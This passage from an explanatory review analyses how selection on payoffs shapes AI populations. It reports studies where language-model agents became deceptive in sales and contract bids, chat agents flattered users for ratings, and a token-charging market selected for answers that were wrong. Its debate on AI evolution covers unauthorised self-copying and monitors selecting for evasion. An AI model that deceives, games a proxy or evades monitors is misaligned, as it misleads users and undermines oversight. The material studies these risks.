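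The loss of immunity resembles forgetting in a coevolutionary algorithm, but competition inside the cells also contributed. Each cell contains about a hundred virus particles, and mutant viruses that made no toxin outcompeted the normal ones. Buskirk and colleagues showed this by repeatedly growing new colonies from single cells, which minimized selection between cells, and finding that all the lines still lost the ability to kill. The researchers suggest that similar competition removed the immunity once no toxin was left to maintain it.

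About half of the 142 populations that Buskirk and colleagues tested had lost some or all of their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about a tenth had also lost immunity. The conditions for such a reversal were therefore common, although the team traced the full sequence in only one population. In *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the experiment, Greig and Ono (2021) write that it confirms that selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true when fitness is measured against the toxin-producing ancestor, but the contest without the virus showed that the mutations in the yeast's own genes were improvements.

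A 1983 result from Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams is less secure. They reported that yeast which had replaced its predecessors several times could lose to earlier members of its own lineage. Buskirk and colleagues argue that the experiment was too short for so many replacements. Paquin and Adams reported four replacements in 245 generations for yeast with one set of chromosomes and six in 305 for yeast with two. The strongest known mutations in those conditions give an advantage of about 30 per cent. Such a mutation takes about 150 generations to spread from one cell to nearly all of 4 billion, because its log-odds must rise from about −22 to 22. Paquin and Adams had probably compared lineages that lived side by side, and rock–paper–scissors cycles among such lineages are well known.

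### Archives of past opponents

If a population loses abilities because no current opponent tests them, a natural remedy is to keep old opponents and continue playing against them. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew built such an archive into selection in 1997 and called it a hall of fame. With the archive, a variant that can no longer beat an old opponent loses points.

Kumar and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test, using a language model to write programs for Core War. In this game, programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each is written to crash the others and be the last one running. In every round, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly rewrites warriors, and selection keeps those that do best against earlier champions. The search also keeps warriors with different behaviours, because a poor program may be a step towards a good one. The best warrior at the end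 of the round becomes the new champion.

The payoff in a battle behaves like a win rate. A battle between N warriors has N units of fitness, which the survivors divide equally at each moment. The average is therefore 1 however well the warriors play, as long as at least one is still running. Kumar and colleagues measured progress separately, by the fraction of 317 human-written warriors, none of them opponents in training, that a new warrior could beat or tie with.

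The first experiment had no changing opponents. For each of 294 human-written warriors, the language model had 1,000 steps to evolve a program against that warrior alone. Between them, the resulting programs beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human-written warriors, but a single program managed only 27.9 per cent on average, because most were specialised for their own target.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 lineages for several rounds and varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Performance against the unseen human warriors rose over the rounds in every condition, even when the only opponent was the latest champion. The number of past opponents had a clearer effect on cycles, meaning sets of three champions in which each beats one of the others. Raising the number from one to ten cut cycles by 77 per cent.

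So a lineage can contain many cycles and still improve on average. However, the changing opponents may not account for all of the improvement. Each round of search starts with all the earlier champions, so later warriors also benefit from the search done in earlier rounds. The setup also has a single line of champions rather than a population in which many variants change their shares at once.

An archive protects against the opponents it contains, and only if the contests with them carry enough weight. In the example of A and B, an archive made up of those two variants would change nothing, because B does better than A against both. Including the 100 outside opponents would help. If they supplied a fraction g of each member's games, B's advantage would be

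0.2(1 − g) − 0.2g = 0.2 − 0.4g.

A would spread once the outside opponents made up more than half of the games. Archives can also have a drawback. In experiments with predator and prey robots, an archive helped later robots beat their ancestors more reliably, but those later robots sometimes lost to robots that had evolved without one.

### Fictitious play and response oracles

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses the whole history more exactly. At each step, a player chooses the best reply to the average of its opponent's past play. A program that plays rock–paper–scissors against itself might start with rock, reply with paper, and keep playing paper until scissors would do equally well against the record. If it switches moves whenever there is a tie, the record after ten steps is four rocks, three papers and three scissors. After 100 steps it is 34, 33 and 33. The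 best reply to that mix gains an average of only 0.01 per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

In a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the method guarantees that the average of all past play approaches a Nash equilibrium, but the latest move does not. After 100 steps, the program still chooses a single move, which an opponent could beat every time. A developer who keeps only the latest policy therefore loses this guarantee. In games with other payoffs, even the average may keep changing.

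Neural networks have too many possible policies for anyone to calculate an exact best reply, so *fictitious self-play* trains an approximate one. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) add a choice of which past policies matter most:

1. Every policy in a pool plays every other, and the results fill a payoff table.
2. An algorithm finds an equilibrium of that table, a mix of policies that no policy in the pool can beat on average.
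3. Training produces a new policy that does as well as possible against the mix.
4. The new policy joins the pool, and the process starts again.

In rock–paper–scissors, a pool that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then an equal mix, which no reply can beat on average, so the process stops. In any two-player game of this kind with a finite number of policies, PSRO with exact best replies will eventually reach an equilibrium of the whole game, though it may have to add a great many policies first. If the replies are only approximate, one also can't tell from a failed search whether the mix is unbeatable or the training was inadequate.

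Recent work uses language models to write the policies. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yoram Bachrach and others that does this for checkers within PSRO. They also cite one by Aaron Dharna, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune that covers a pursuit game and a game in which one side tries to break through a language model's safeguards. The Core War method is simpler than PSRO because it puts each new warrior into a single battle with all the earlier champions, without calculating an equilibrium.

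### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, trained in a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents played themselves and past members of the league, and most often faced the opponents they found hardest to beat. Main exploiters trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters' purpose was to win games by exposing hidden weaknesses, so that the main agents had to correct them. An exploiter did not have to be a good all-round player to do this.

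No theorem guarantees that such a league will reach an equilibrium or find every weakness. The evidence that it produced strong players came from online games against people in 2019, in which AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. The league's internal ratings could not have shown this, because they compared the agents only with each other.

All these methods address the problem of variants that beat recent opponents but lose to others. They don't help if winning is the wrong goal. Given A and B, fictitious play and PSRO both settle on B alone, because B is the best reply to every mix of the two. The pair contains no cycle, and B deserves its higher head-to-head rating, but it still scores 60 on the benchmark.

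### When winning does track skill

In many games, cycles are a minor complication. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the strategies in games such as Go, noughts and crosses and StarCraft II form a spinning top. Height represents general skill, which they call transitive strength, and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of similar skill. The shape is widest in the middle, where players have many distinct styles that beat each other in circles, and narrows towards both the weakest strategies and perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a wide class of games has this shape and find it in nine games they tested.

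The shape explains why population size matters. If three styles at the same skill level form a cycle, a learner that trains only against the latest winner can move between them forever. When the population contains all three, a newcomer that loses to any of them has a weakness that selection can act on, and the surest way to beat the whole population is to play at a higher level. A population therefore has to be large enough to cover the cycles at its own level, which takes fewer members near the top.

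Records of human play support this for chess. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analyses games from two online chess sites and finds the spinning-top shape under different measures of skill and of cycles. It sorts strategies into layers, each an equilibrium mix of the strategies left after removing the stronger layers. The layers rarely contain many more than 50 strategies. In simulated training on these data, populations starting with at least 50 members converged.

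In such games, a variant that beats a broad sample of the current population is probably better in general, even though the mean win rate stays at one half. The extreme case is the number game with a single skill, where a higher number beats every lower one and selection takes both populations to 100. Two of Kumar and colleagues' findings also fit this account. The Core War warriors improved against unseen opponents, and warriors from separate lineages came to behave more alike over the rounds, as one would expect if there are fewer ways to play well than to play moderately well. The convergence is weak, though, and appears only when the researchers combine many lineages.

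The evidence for spinning tops comes from games with fixed rules, where skill means the ability to win against a wide range of opponents. It supports selection by win rate when that ability is also the objective. Even then, the results depend heavily on the range of opponents, as shown by the Core War programs that trained against a single warrior.

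## Selection on a payoff that is not the objective

Instead of selecting on what they want, developers might select on win rate or on many other payoffs, such as user ratings, sales, votes or low running costs. Selection on such a payoff can lower the mean objective even if the variants don't affect one another, as with the flattering chat agents that users rated highly.

### The slope between payoff and objective

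Suppose that each variant has a fixed payoff f and a fixed value of the objective, z. With perfect copying, only the covariance term of the Price equation remains, and in continuous time the mean objective changes at a rate of

dz̄/dt = Cov(f, z).

The mean payoff rises at a rate of Var(f), so each unit of increase changes the mean objective by Cov(f, z)/Var(f). This ratio is the slope of the best-fit line of the objective against the payoff, with each variant weighted by its share. For the chat agents, one extra rating point goes with 30 percentage points fewer correct answers, so the slope is −30.

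With two variants the slope never changes, but with three or more it can switch sign as the shares shift. Suppose a developer wants customer-service agents to solve problems but copies them according to how many requests they close per hour. Confused agents close 1 request per hour and solve 20 per cent of problems. Competent agents close 3 and solve 80 per cent. Hasty agents mark problems as solved too early, so they close 4 but solve 40 per cent.

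| Time | Confused | Competent | Hasty | Mean requests closed | Mean problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 1.85 | 42% |
| 1 | 14% | 62% | 24% | 2.95 | 62% |
| 2 | 2% | 48% | 51% | 3.48 | 59% |
| 4 | 0% | 11% | 89% | 3.89 | 45% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 3.98 | 41% |

At first, most of the variation in payoff is between confused agents and the others, so agents that close more requests also tend to solve more problems. Once the confused agents are nearly gone, the remaining variation is between competent and hasty agents, and the slope is about −40. The mean payoff rises throughout, while the mean objective rises by 20 points and then falls back to its starting value. A developer who compared the payoff with the objective only at the start would have found that they agreed.

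### A market for arithmetic

Selection on one trait also changes any other trait that varies with it. Biologists call two traits *correlated* if they evolve together because they share an underlying mechanism. If the payoff f rises by β for each unit of a trait y and depends on nothing else, then Cov(f, z) = β Cov(y, z), so selection changes the objective z even though z has no effect on the payoff.

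In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues produced this effect in a population of language-model agents. Each run had 20 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The rest of the payment rule depended on the condition:

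- In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, and tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes) were free.
- In the token condition, each token that an agent wrote cost 1 unit, and wrong answers carried no fine.

Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace each one, the program picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan around the incentives. They also did not trade or communicate, so one agent's answers had no effect on another's income.

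An agent broke even at 80 per cent accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. The average agent started far from breaking even in either, losing about 215 units per round in the accuracy condition and about 209 in the token condition. At that rate, it would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition, including a neutral condition with no payments.

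| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the token condition, the average payoff per round rose from about −209 to −60 units, while accuracy fell by almost three quarters. The payoff is 100 minus the number of tokens, so β is −1 and accuracy falls if it is positively correlated with token use. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation was 0.82. Pilgrim and colleagues had disabled the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through a problem in steps only by writing them in its answer, which used tokens and lowered its payoff.

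The prompts changed accordingly. By the final rounds, prompts in the token condition included "You are a silent calculator" and "no reasoning, no steps shown", while the accuracy condition had prompts that included "Double-check your calculations".

### What the neutral condition rules out

Accuracy could also change because of a bias in how Claude rewrites prompts. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out this kind of bias in their donation-game societies. To measure it, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two random agents each round in the neutral condition and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

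The neutral condition rules out rewriting as the explanation for the fall in accuracy when tokens were charged. Accuracy tended to rise without selection, so selection apparently had to overcome that tendency. Final accuracy was 10 per cent in the token condition and 67 per cent in the neutral condition, a gap too large and consistent to attribute to chance. Agents were replaced at almost the same rate in both conditions, but an average of only 1.3 of the 20 founding lineages survived in the token condition, compared with 6.7 in the neutral condition. In eight of the ten token runs, every final agent descended from one founder.

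The rise in accuracy when errors were fined is harder to divide between selection and rewriting. Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but with only ten runs this is weak evidence that rewriting had no effect. Final accuracy was significantly higher when errors were fined (94 per cent) than in the neutral condition (67 per cent), so selection contributed, but rewriting might account for part of the 57-point rise. Token use also increased when errors were fined, but the increase was not significantly different from that in the neutral condition, so selection may not have contributed to it.

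Subtracting the neutral change from the total would not give selection's exact contribution. The accuracy condition replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the neutral condition, so its prompts were rewritten fewer times. Claude may also rewrite a prompt that demands silence differently from one that asks for care, so the effect of rewriting may depend on which prompts selection has already favoured.

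The correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.78 in the neutral condition, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 in the two markets, so it comes from how the model does arithmetic, not from selection. On a task the model could do equally well without written steps, charging for tokens would shorten the answers without making them worse.

Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task and adjusted some of the experiment's settings in a pilot. Many buyers cannot or do not check the answers they receive, and most providers have to limit token use. The market that charged for tokens is an extreme version of that situation, since few customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times in ten.

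### Training a model to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar conflict between payoff and objective, but in individually trained models rather than a population of variants. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

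The next table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is against the same model before this training, so 50 per cent means no improvement. GPT-4o judged whether messages were misleading.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
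| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, while the trained model's pitch called it silicone, which was not in the product description. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media, and both increased in both models. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased even though the posts won more readers.

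The paper's best-known figures make the link between sales and deception look closer than it is. Its abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. For Llama, training on the preferred messages alone raised sales by 6.3 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. The rises in deception are also relative to low starting rates. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts.

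The gain in persuasiveness extended from simulated readers to human ones. When people compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training with text feedback, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent.

A kind of selection still acts here, but on messages. If readers prefer misleading messages slightly more often than honest ones, the share of misleading messages is higher among the preferred messages than in the full set, and the difference is a covariance between winning and misleading. Training then changes the whole model, which may enlarge or erase the difference. El and Zou compare the trained models with the originals. Adding a model trained on randomly chosen messages would provide a control, like the neutral condition in the arithmetic market, for measuring how much of the change comes from training on the model's own writing.

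### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), each agent revised its own instructions and no variant replaced another, although the title suggests evolution. Two agents competed for a contract in each of 50 business scenarios. Each had a private description of its abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based on the agents' claims, while another copy played an auditor and compared those claims with the private descriptions. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once.

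The following ranges cover six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns that contained deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The agents were already deceptive in most sessions, so competition did not turn honest agents into dishonest ones. They deceived more often after rewriting, but the number of contracts they won grew much more than their deception did, so other improvements in their bids may also have helped them win.

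In another version, Ying and colleagues told the agents to favour honest strategies when rewriting their instructions. Gemini then won every contract while deceiving in only about 40 per cent of its turns. But this is not clear evidence that honesty can win, because the auditor counted more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without such guidance. Strategies from the honest version also transferred less well to new scenarios. Qwen won 67 per cent of contracts with them, compared with 100 per cent using strategies it wrote under instructions to deceive.

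Ying and colleagues call deception an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which in evolutionary theory means a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. To test for that, they would have had to add a few honest agents to a population of deceptive ones and copy the more successful agents. Their experiment instead shows how an agent changes its behaviour after one round of feedback, which is a form of learning.

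### Will deployed AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which selection was certain to occur. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems in ordinary use will evolve in a similar way, and whether the result would be dangerous.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will act on AI systems and would favor undesirable traits. He relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. He argues that AI systems meet these conditions because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of those that do well. He expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to whichever agents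 help them beat their rivals, and those agents to be deceptive and seek power.

Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, though the word does not imply a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, uses it for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems behaves selfishly, because people lose some control over the systems they build.

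The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because dog breeding meets them too and has produced many gentle and obedient breeds. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and it goes feral if its members escape that control. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to cover both cases, but that his conclusion holds only when nobody guides the process.

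*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without such control. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* treats the two pairs of terms as equivalent. The two sides also agree that uncontrolled evolution of capable AI systems would be very dangerous, but they disagree about how likely it is. Each side's case depends on the following premises.

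| | Case that harmful evolution is likely | Case that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | AI systems can design improvements instead of waiting for random mutations | Engineers choose most changes with foresight, often as large redesigns |
| Inheritance | Systems can pass on what they have learned and take in code from elsewhere | Developers share features so widely that separate lineages blur |
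| Selection | Competition and imperfect control determine what spreads | People decide which systems to release, copy and discard |

The two sides mostly accept the same facts about variation and inheritance but draw opposite conclusions. Boudry and Friederich think that exchange between lineages weakens natural selection. The technology site Stuff compares this kind of exchange to bacteria taking up useful genes from each other. It also reports Müller and colleagues' view that a language model could work out which functions it needed to survive and find code that provides them. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

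Blurred lineages do little to stop selection from lowering the average. A variant can be a piece of code or a prompt as well as a whole system, and its share still grows if companies copy it from each other because it is profitable. Engineers' foresight is a stronger objection, because it can directly counteract selection. If selection lowers average accuracy by 2 points per generation while engineers raise the accuracy of each new version by 3 points, the average rises. But the engineers have to notice the problem and want to correct it.

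The most important question is therefore who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to remove systems that seem deceptive or power-seeking, which would put those traits at a disadvantage. They also argue that competition need not make a technology less safe. Flying has become much safer because airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and because regulators and accident investigators add to the pressure. Nuclear power has also become safer, although some critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

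The comparison with aviation works only if customers and regulators can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has more possible uses than a reactor and more ways of going wrong, and that even its designers don't understand well how it works, but they reply that plant breeders also worked for centuries without understanding inheritance. This supports their claim that ignorance of the mechanism does not make selection blind, but it is less reassuring about safety, because breeders, as they mention, sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

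In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues make a similar point about AI. Breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, for instance, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of revealing no failures.

Boudry counts the selection of system prompts as domesticated evolution when people define the benchmarks and control reproduction. The arithmetic market meets that test, since the experimenters wrote the payment rules and their program made every copy. Accuracy still fell to 10 per cent when they charged for tokens. Control over reproduction therefore protects a trait only if the selectors reward it or something correlated with it. The result is consistent with the position of Boudry and Friederich, who say that domesticated does not mean safe. It does not support Hendrycks's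 prediction of power-seeking agents, because the silent calculators collected payment for useless answers but gained no control over anyone.

Deception could let a harmful trait survive by hiding it from selectors who would otherwise reject it. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness evolved. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and reacting, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. Müller and colleagues consider the origin of deception less important. They argue that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives a system leverage over people that it could use to gain the ability to reproduce with heritable variation.

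They also argue that attempts to control AI can select for evasion. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports their comparison with bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. If a monitor deletes 99 per cent of one variant's unauthorised copies and 90 per cent of another's, the second variant's copies survive at ten times the rate, and its share grows even if the two are otherwise identical. The argument holds only if some systems already copy themselves without permission, vary in how well they avoid deletion, and pass that difference on to their copies.

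There is some evidence for the first of these conditions. Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems that copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and of others that broke into computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. Boudry and Friederich similarly class most computer viruses as only marginal cases of natural selection, because the viruses multiply but do not mutate. However fast a population of identical copies grows, it has no variance for selection to act on.

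Boudry, in a published commentary, says Müller and colleagues "overstated" how close the danger is. They reply, in part, that regulators should act before the evidence is conclusive because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. This precautionary argument is about how to act under uncertainty and does not make the evolutionary forecast more probable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but object that regulators cannot apply it without a reproducible way to determine when a deployed system has become able to evolve.

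## Measuring the change and altering the rules of selection

Before one variant takes over, a developer who copies successful agents can usually find out whether the copying lowers the objective. The payoff alone does not show this, so the developer has to record the objective separately and compare variants under several conditions.

### What to measure

The simplest measurement is the *monoculture score*, the average objective of a population with only one variant. If B's score is lower than A's, a complete takeover by B lowers the average. In the donation game, cooperators score 2 and defectors score 0. Monoculture scores don't show whether a takeover will happen, and they undervalue variants that need each other, such as the members of the hypercycle, which score 0 alone.

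To predict a takeover, the developer measures both variants' payoffs at several mixes of the two. If members meet in random pairs, four averages are enough: A's payoff against A and against B, and B's payoff against A and against B. The payoffs at any mix are weighted averages of these. For groups of six, the developer has to test seven line-ups, from no Bs to six, as in Huynh and colleagues' games with Qwen and Gemini. If all the agents share one market, the developer has to run the whole population at each mix.

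Small advantages take many games to detect. Suppose payoffs vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 2, and B's true advantage is 0.1. The developer needs about 3,200 games per variant before that advantage is twice its standard error. Yet the same advantage would take B from 10 to 90 per cent of the population in 44 units of time.

Testing variants against a fixed panel of opponents and tasks shows whether their ability is changing. The panel plays no part in selection, unlike the archives of past opponents used in self-play. However, panel scores can miss the harm a variant does to other members of the population. In the donation game, a defector scores 1 more than a cooperator against a fixed panel, and the harm it does appears only in the panel members' own scores. Monoculture scores, which measure how a variant does among copies of itself, reveal this harm because it lowers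 the variant's own score.

The last measurement is a control without selection. It resembles Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, but has as many replacements as the population under selection. If the objective falls equally in both populations, selection did not cause the decline.

### Splitting a logged change

A developer often has only a log of each variant's share and score. Suppose the log contains the following figures for two variants, where the score is the objective.

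| | Share before | Share after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12 | 9 |
| Mean | | | 10.8 | 8.2 |

The mean falls by 2.6. The part due to *composition* is the change in shares at the old scores:

(−0.2 × 10) + (0.2 × 12) = +0.4.

The part due to *scores* is the change in scores at the new shares:

(0.4 × −3) + (0.6 × −3) = −3.0.

These are the two terms of the Price equation. Their sizes generally depend on the order of calculation. If B's score had fallen only to 11, this method would give +0.4 and −1.8, while valuing the change in shares at the new scores would give +0.8 and −2.2. Both pairs add up to −1.4, but a developer who compares the terms across several periods should use the same order throughout.

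In the log, B outscores A by 2 points at both dates and its share grows by half. A report that listed only rankings and shares would make this look like a success, although B now scores less than A did at the start. The shift towards the higher scorer can even hide the loss by raising the mean while both scores fall. If B's share goes from 10 to 90 per cent while the scores of A and B drop from 10 and 14 to 7 and 11, the mean rises from 10.4 to 10.6. The change in shares adds 3.2 and the falling scores subtract 3.0. Once B has nearly taken over, its growing share can add little more to the mean, so any further fall in scores lowers the mean by almost the full amount.

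This accounting does not show why the scores fell. B might lower all the scores as it spreads, but the tasks might also have become harder, or a supplier might have changed the underlying model. The +0.4 might not come from selection either, because B's share would also grow if the developer launched more copies of it.

One way to separate these causes is to run the old mix again under the new conditions. If A and B return to 10 and 12, the change in the mix caused the fall. If they stay at 7 and 9, something else caused it. If they score 9 and 11, the new conditions account for one point of the fall and the new mix for two. The control population then shows whether the mix would have changed this way without selection.

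### Fines and partners of the same type

If selection is lowering the objective, the developer can change what members earn or whom they meet. In the donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, suppose each defection carries a fine of f. Defectors then earn 3x − f and cooperators 3x − 1, where x is the share of cooperators. Cooperators spread if f exceeds 1, the cost of cooperating, regardless of the benefit.

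A fine of 0.5 only halves the speed at which cooperation disappears. A fine of 2 exactly reverses the original dynamics, so cooperation rises from 10 to 90 per cent in 4.4 units of time. If the population gets the fines back in equal shares, the mean payoff rises from 0.2 to 1.8. If the money leaves the population, the mean rises from −1.6 to 1.6.

The fine must be larger when detection is imperfect. If the developer catches 30 per cent of defections and wrongly fines 5 per cent of cooperators, a defector's expected fine is only 0.25f larger than a cooperator's, so f must exceed 4.

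A fine also has to stay in force. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) tested an outside planner that altered the incentives of learning agents in three games. The agents never reached mutual cooperation without the planner but usually did with it. Whether cooperation lasted after the planner stopped depended on the game. In the donation game, removing the fine restores the defectors' lead of 1, and selection then undoes the improvement.

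Changing who meets whom can make cooperation spread without any payments. Suppose that with probability r a player is matched with its own type, and otherwise with a random member of the population. A cooperator earns 3[r + (1 − r)x] − 1 and a defector earns 3(1 − r)x. The difference is 3r − 1, so cooperation spreads when r exceeds c/b, which is one third here. This is the earlier condition for groups, bF > c, with r in place of F.

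For relatives, the condition is Hamilton's rule. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines r in this case as the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent. It is one half for full siblings and one quarter for half-siblings, so with these payoffs selection favours helping full siblings but not half-siblings.

Software agents can produce a similar effect by dropping partners who defect. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a system called RepuNet raised cooperation among language-model agents from 19 to 85 per cent in public goods games. RepuNet used reputations as well as letting agents cut links, so this result does not isolate the effect of either.

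A fine for not helping can make helping spread even when helping leaves the population worse off. If helping costs 1 and gives the partner only 0.5, a fine of 2 is enough. Assortment cannot do this, because it requires r to exceed c/b, and r is never more than 1, which is too low when the cost is greater than the benefit.

### Repetition, reputation and contracts

Repeated play gives a player a reason to care about its partner's next move. *Evolution of Cooperation* credits Robert Trivers with using reciprocity to explain cooperation between non-relatives. Suppose that after each round of the donation game, the same pair plays again with probability w. A reciprocator helps in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

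Two reciprocators each earn 2 per round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A defector gets 3 from a reciprocator once and then nothing. Reciprocators can therefore keep out a rare defector if 2/(1 − w) exceeds 3, which again requires w to exceed c/b, or one third.

But repetition favours cooperation only when reciprocators are common enough. With w = 0.8, two reciprocators paired together earn 10 each. If their share of the population is x, reciprocators average 10x − (1 − x) and defectors average 3x, so reciprocators spread only when their share is above 12.5 per cent. Below that, they lose too much to defectors in first rounds. This threshold can't be worked out from the monoculture scores, 10 and 0, so the developer needs payoffs at several mixes of the two strategies.

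Reputation can also stop defectors from spreading when partners keep changing. Suppose members help everyone except known defectors, and each recognises a defector with probability q. A rare defector earns 3(1 − q) while the others earn 2, so it does worse than they do if q exceeds one third. This assumes that members reward a good record.

A binding contract works like a fine that players accept in advance. If a defector must pay a cooperating partner t, cooperating is the better reply whenever t exceeds 1. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies contracts in which players instead set penalties for themselves in a prisoner's dilemma of any size. It finds that if a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is a dominant strategy, meaning no player can do better by refusing, because a refusal leaves everyone in the original game, where all defect.

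### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared these methods using language models. They chose four games in which individual and collective interests conflict:

- a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2;
- a three-player public good with a multiplier of 1.5;
- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return;
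- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other until both charge the lowest price.

The six variants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each variant played every other variant and itself, and was told to maximise its own points. These match-ups give both the monoculture scores and the payoffs for any mix.

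Besides repetition, reputation and contracts, Tewolde and colleagues tested *mediation*, in which players can let a third party choose for them. For example, a mediator might cooperate on everyone's behalf if all players delegate, but defect on behalf of those who delegated if any player does not. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. In the repeated games, the probability of continuing after each round was 0.8.

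In the next table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games. The last column gives the result after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares.

| Rules | Welfare with equal shares | Welfare after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
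| Reputation, with records of past partners | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

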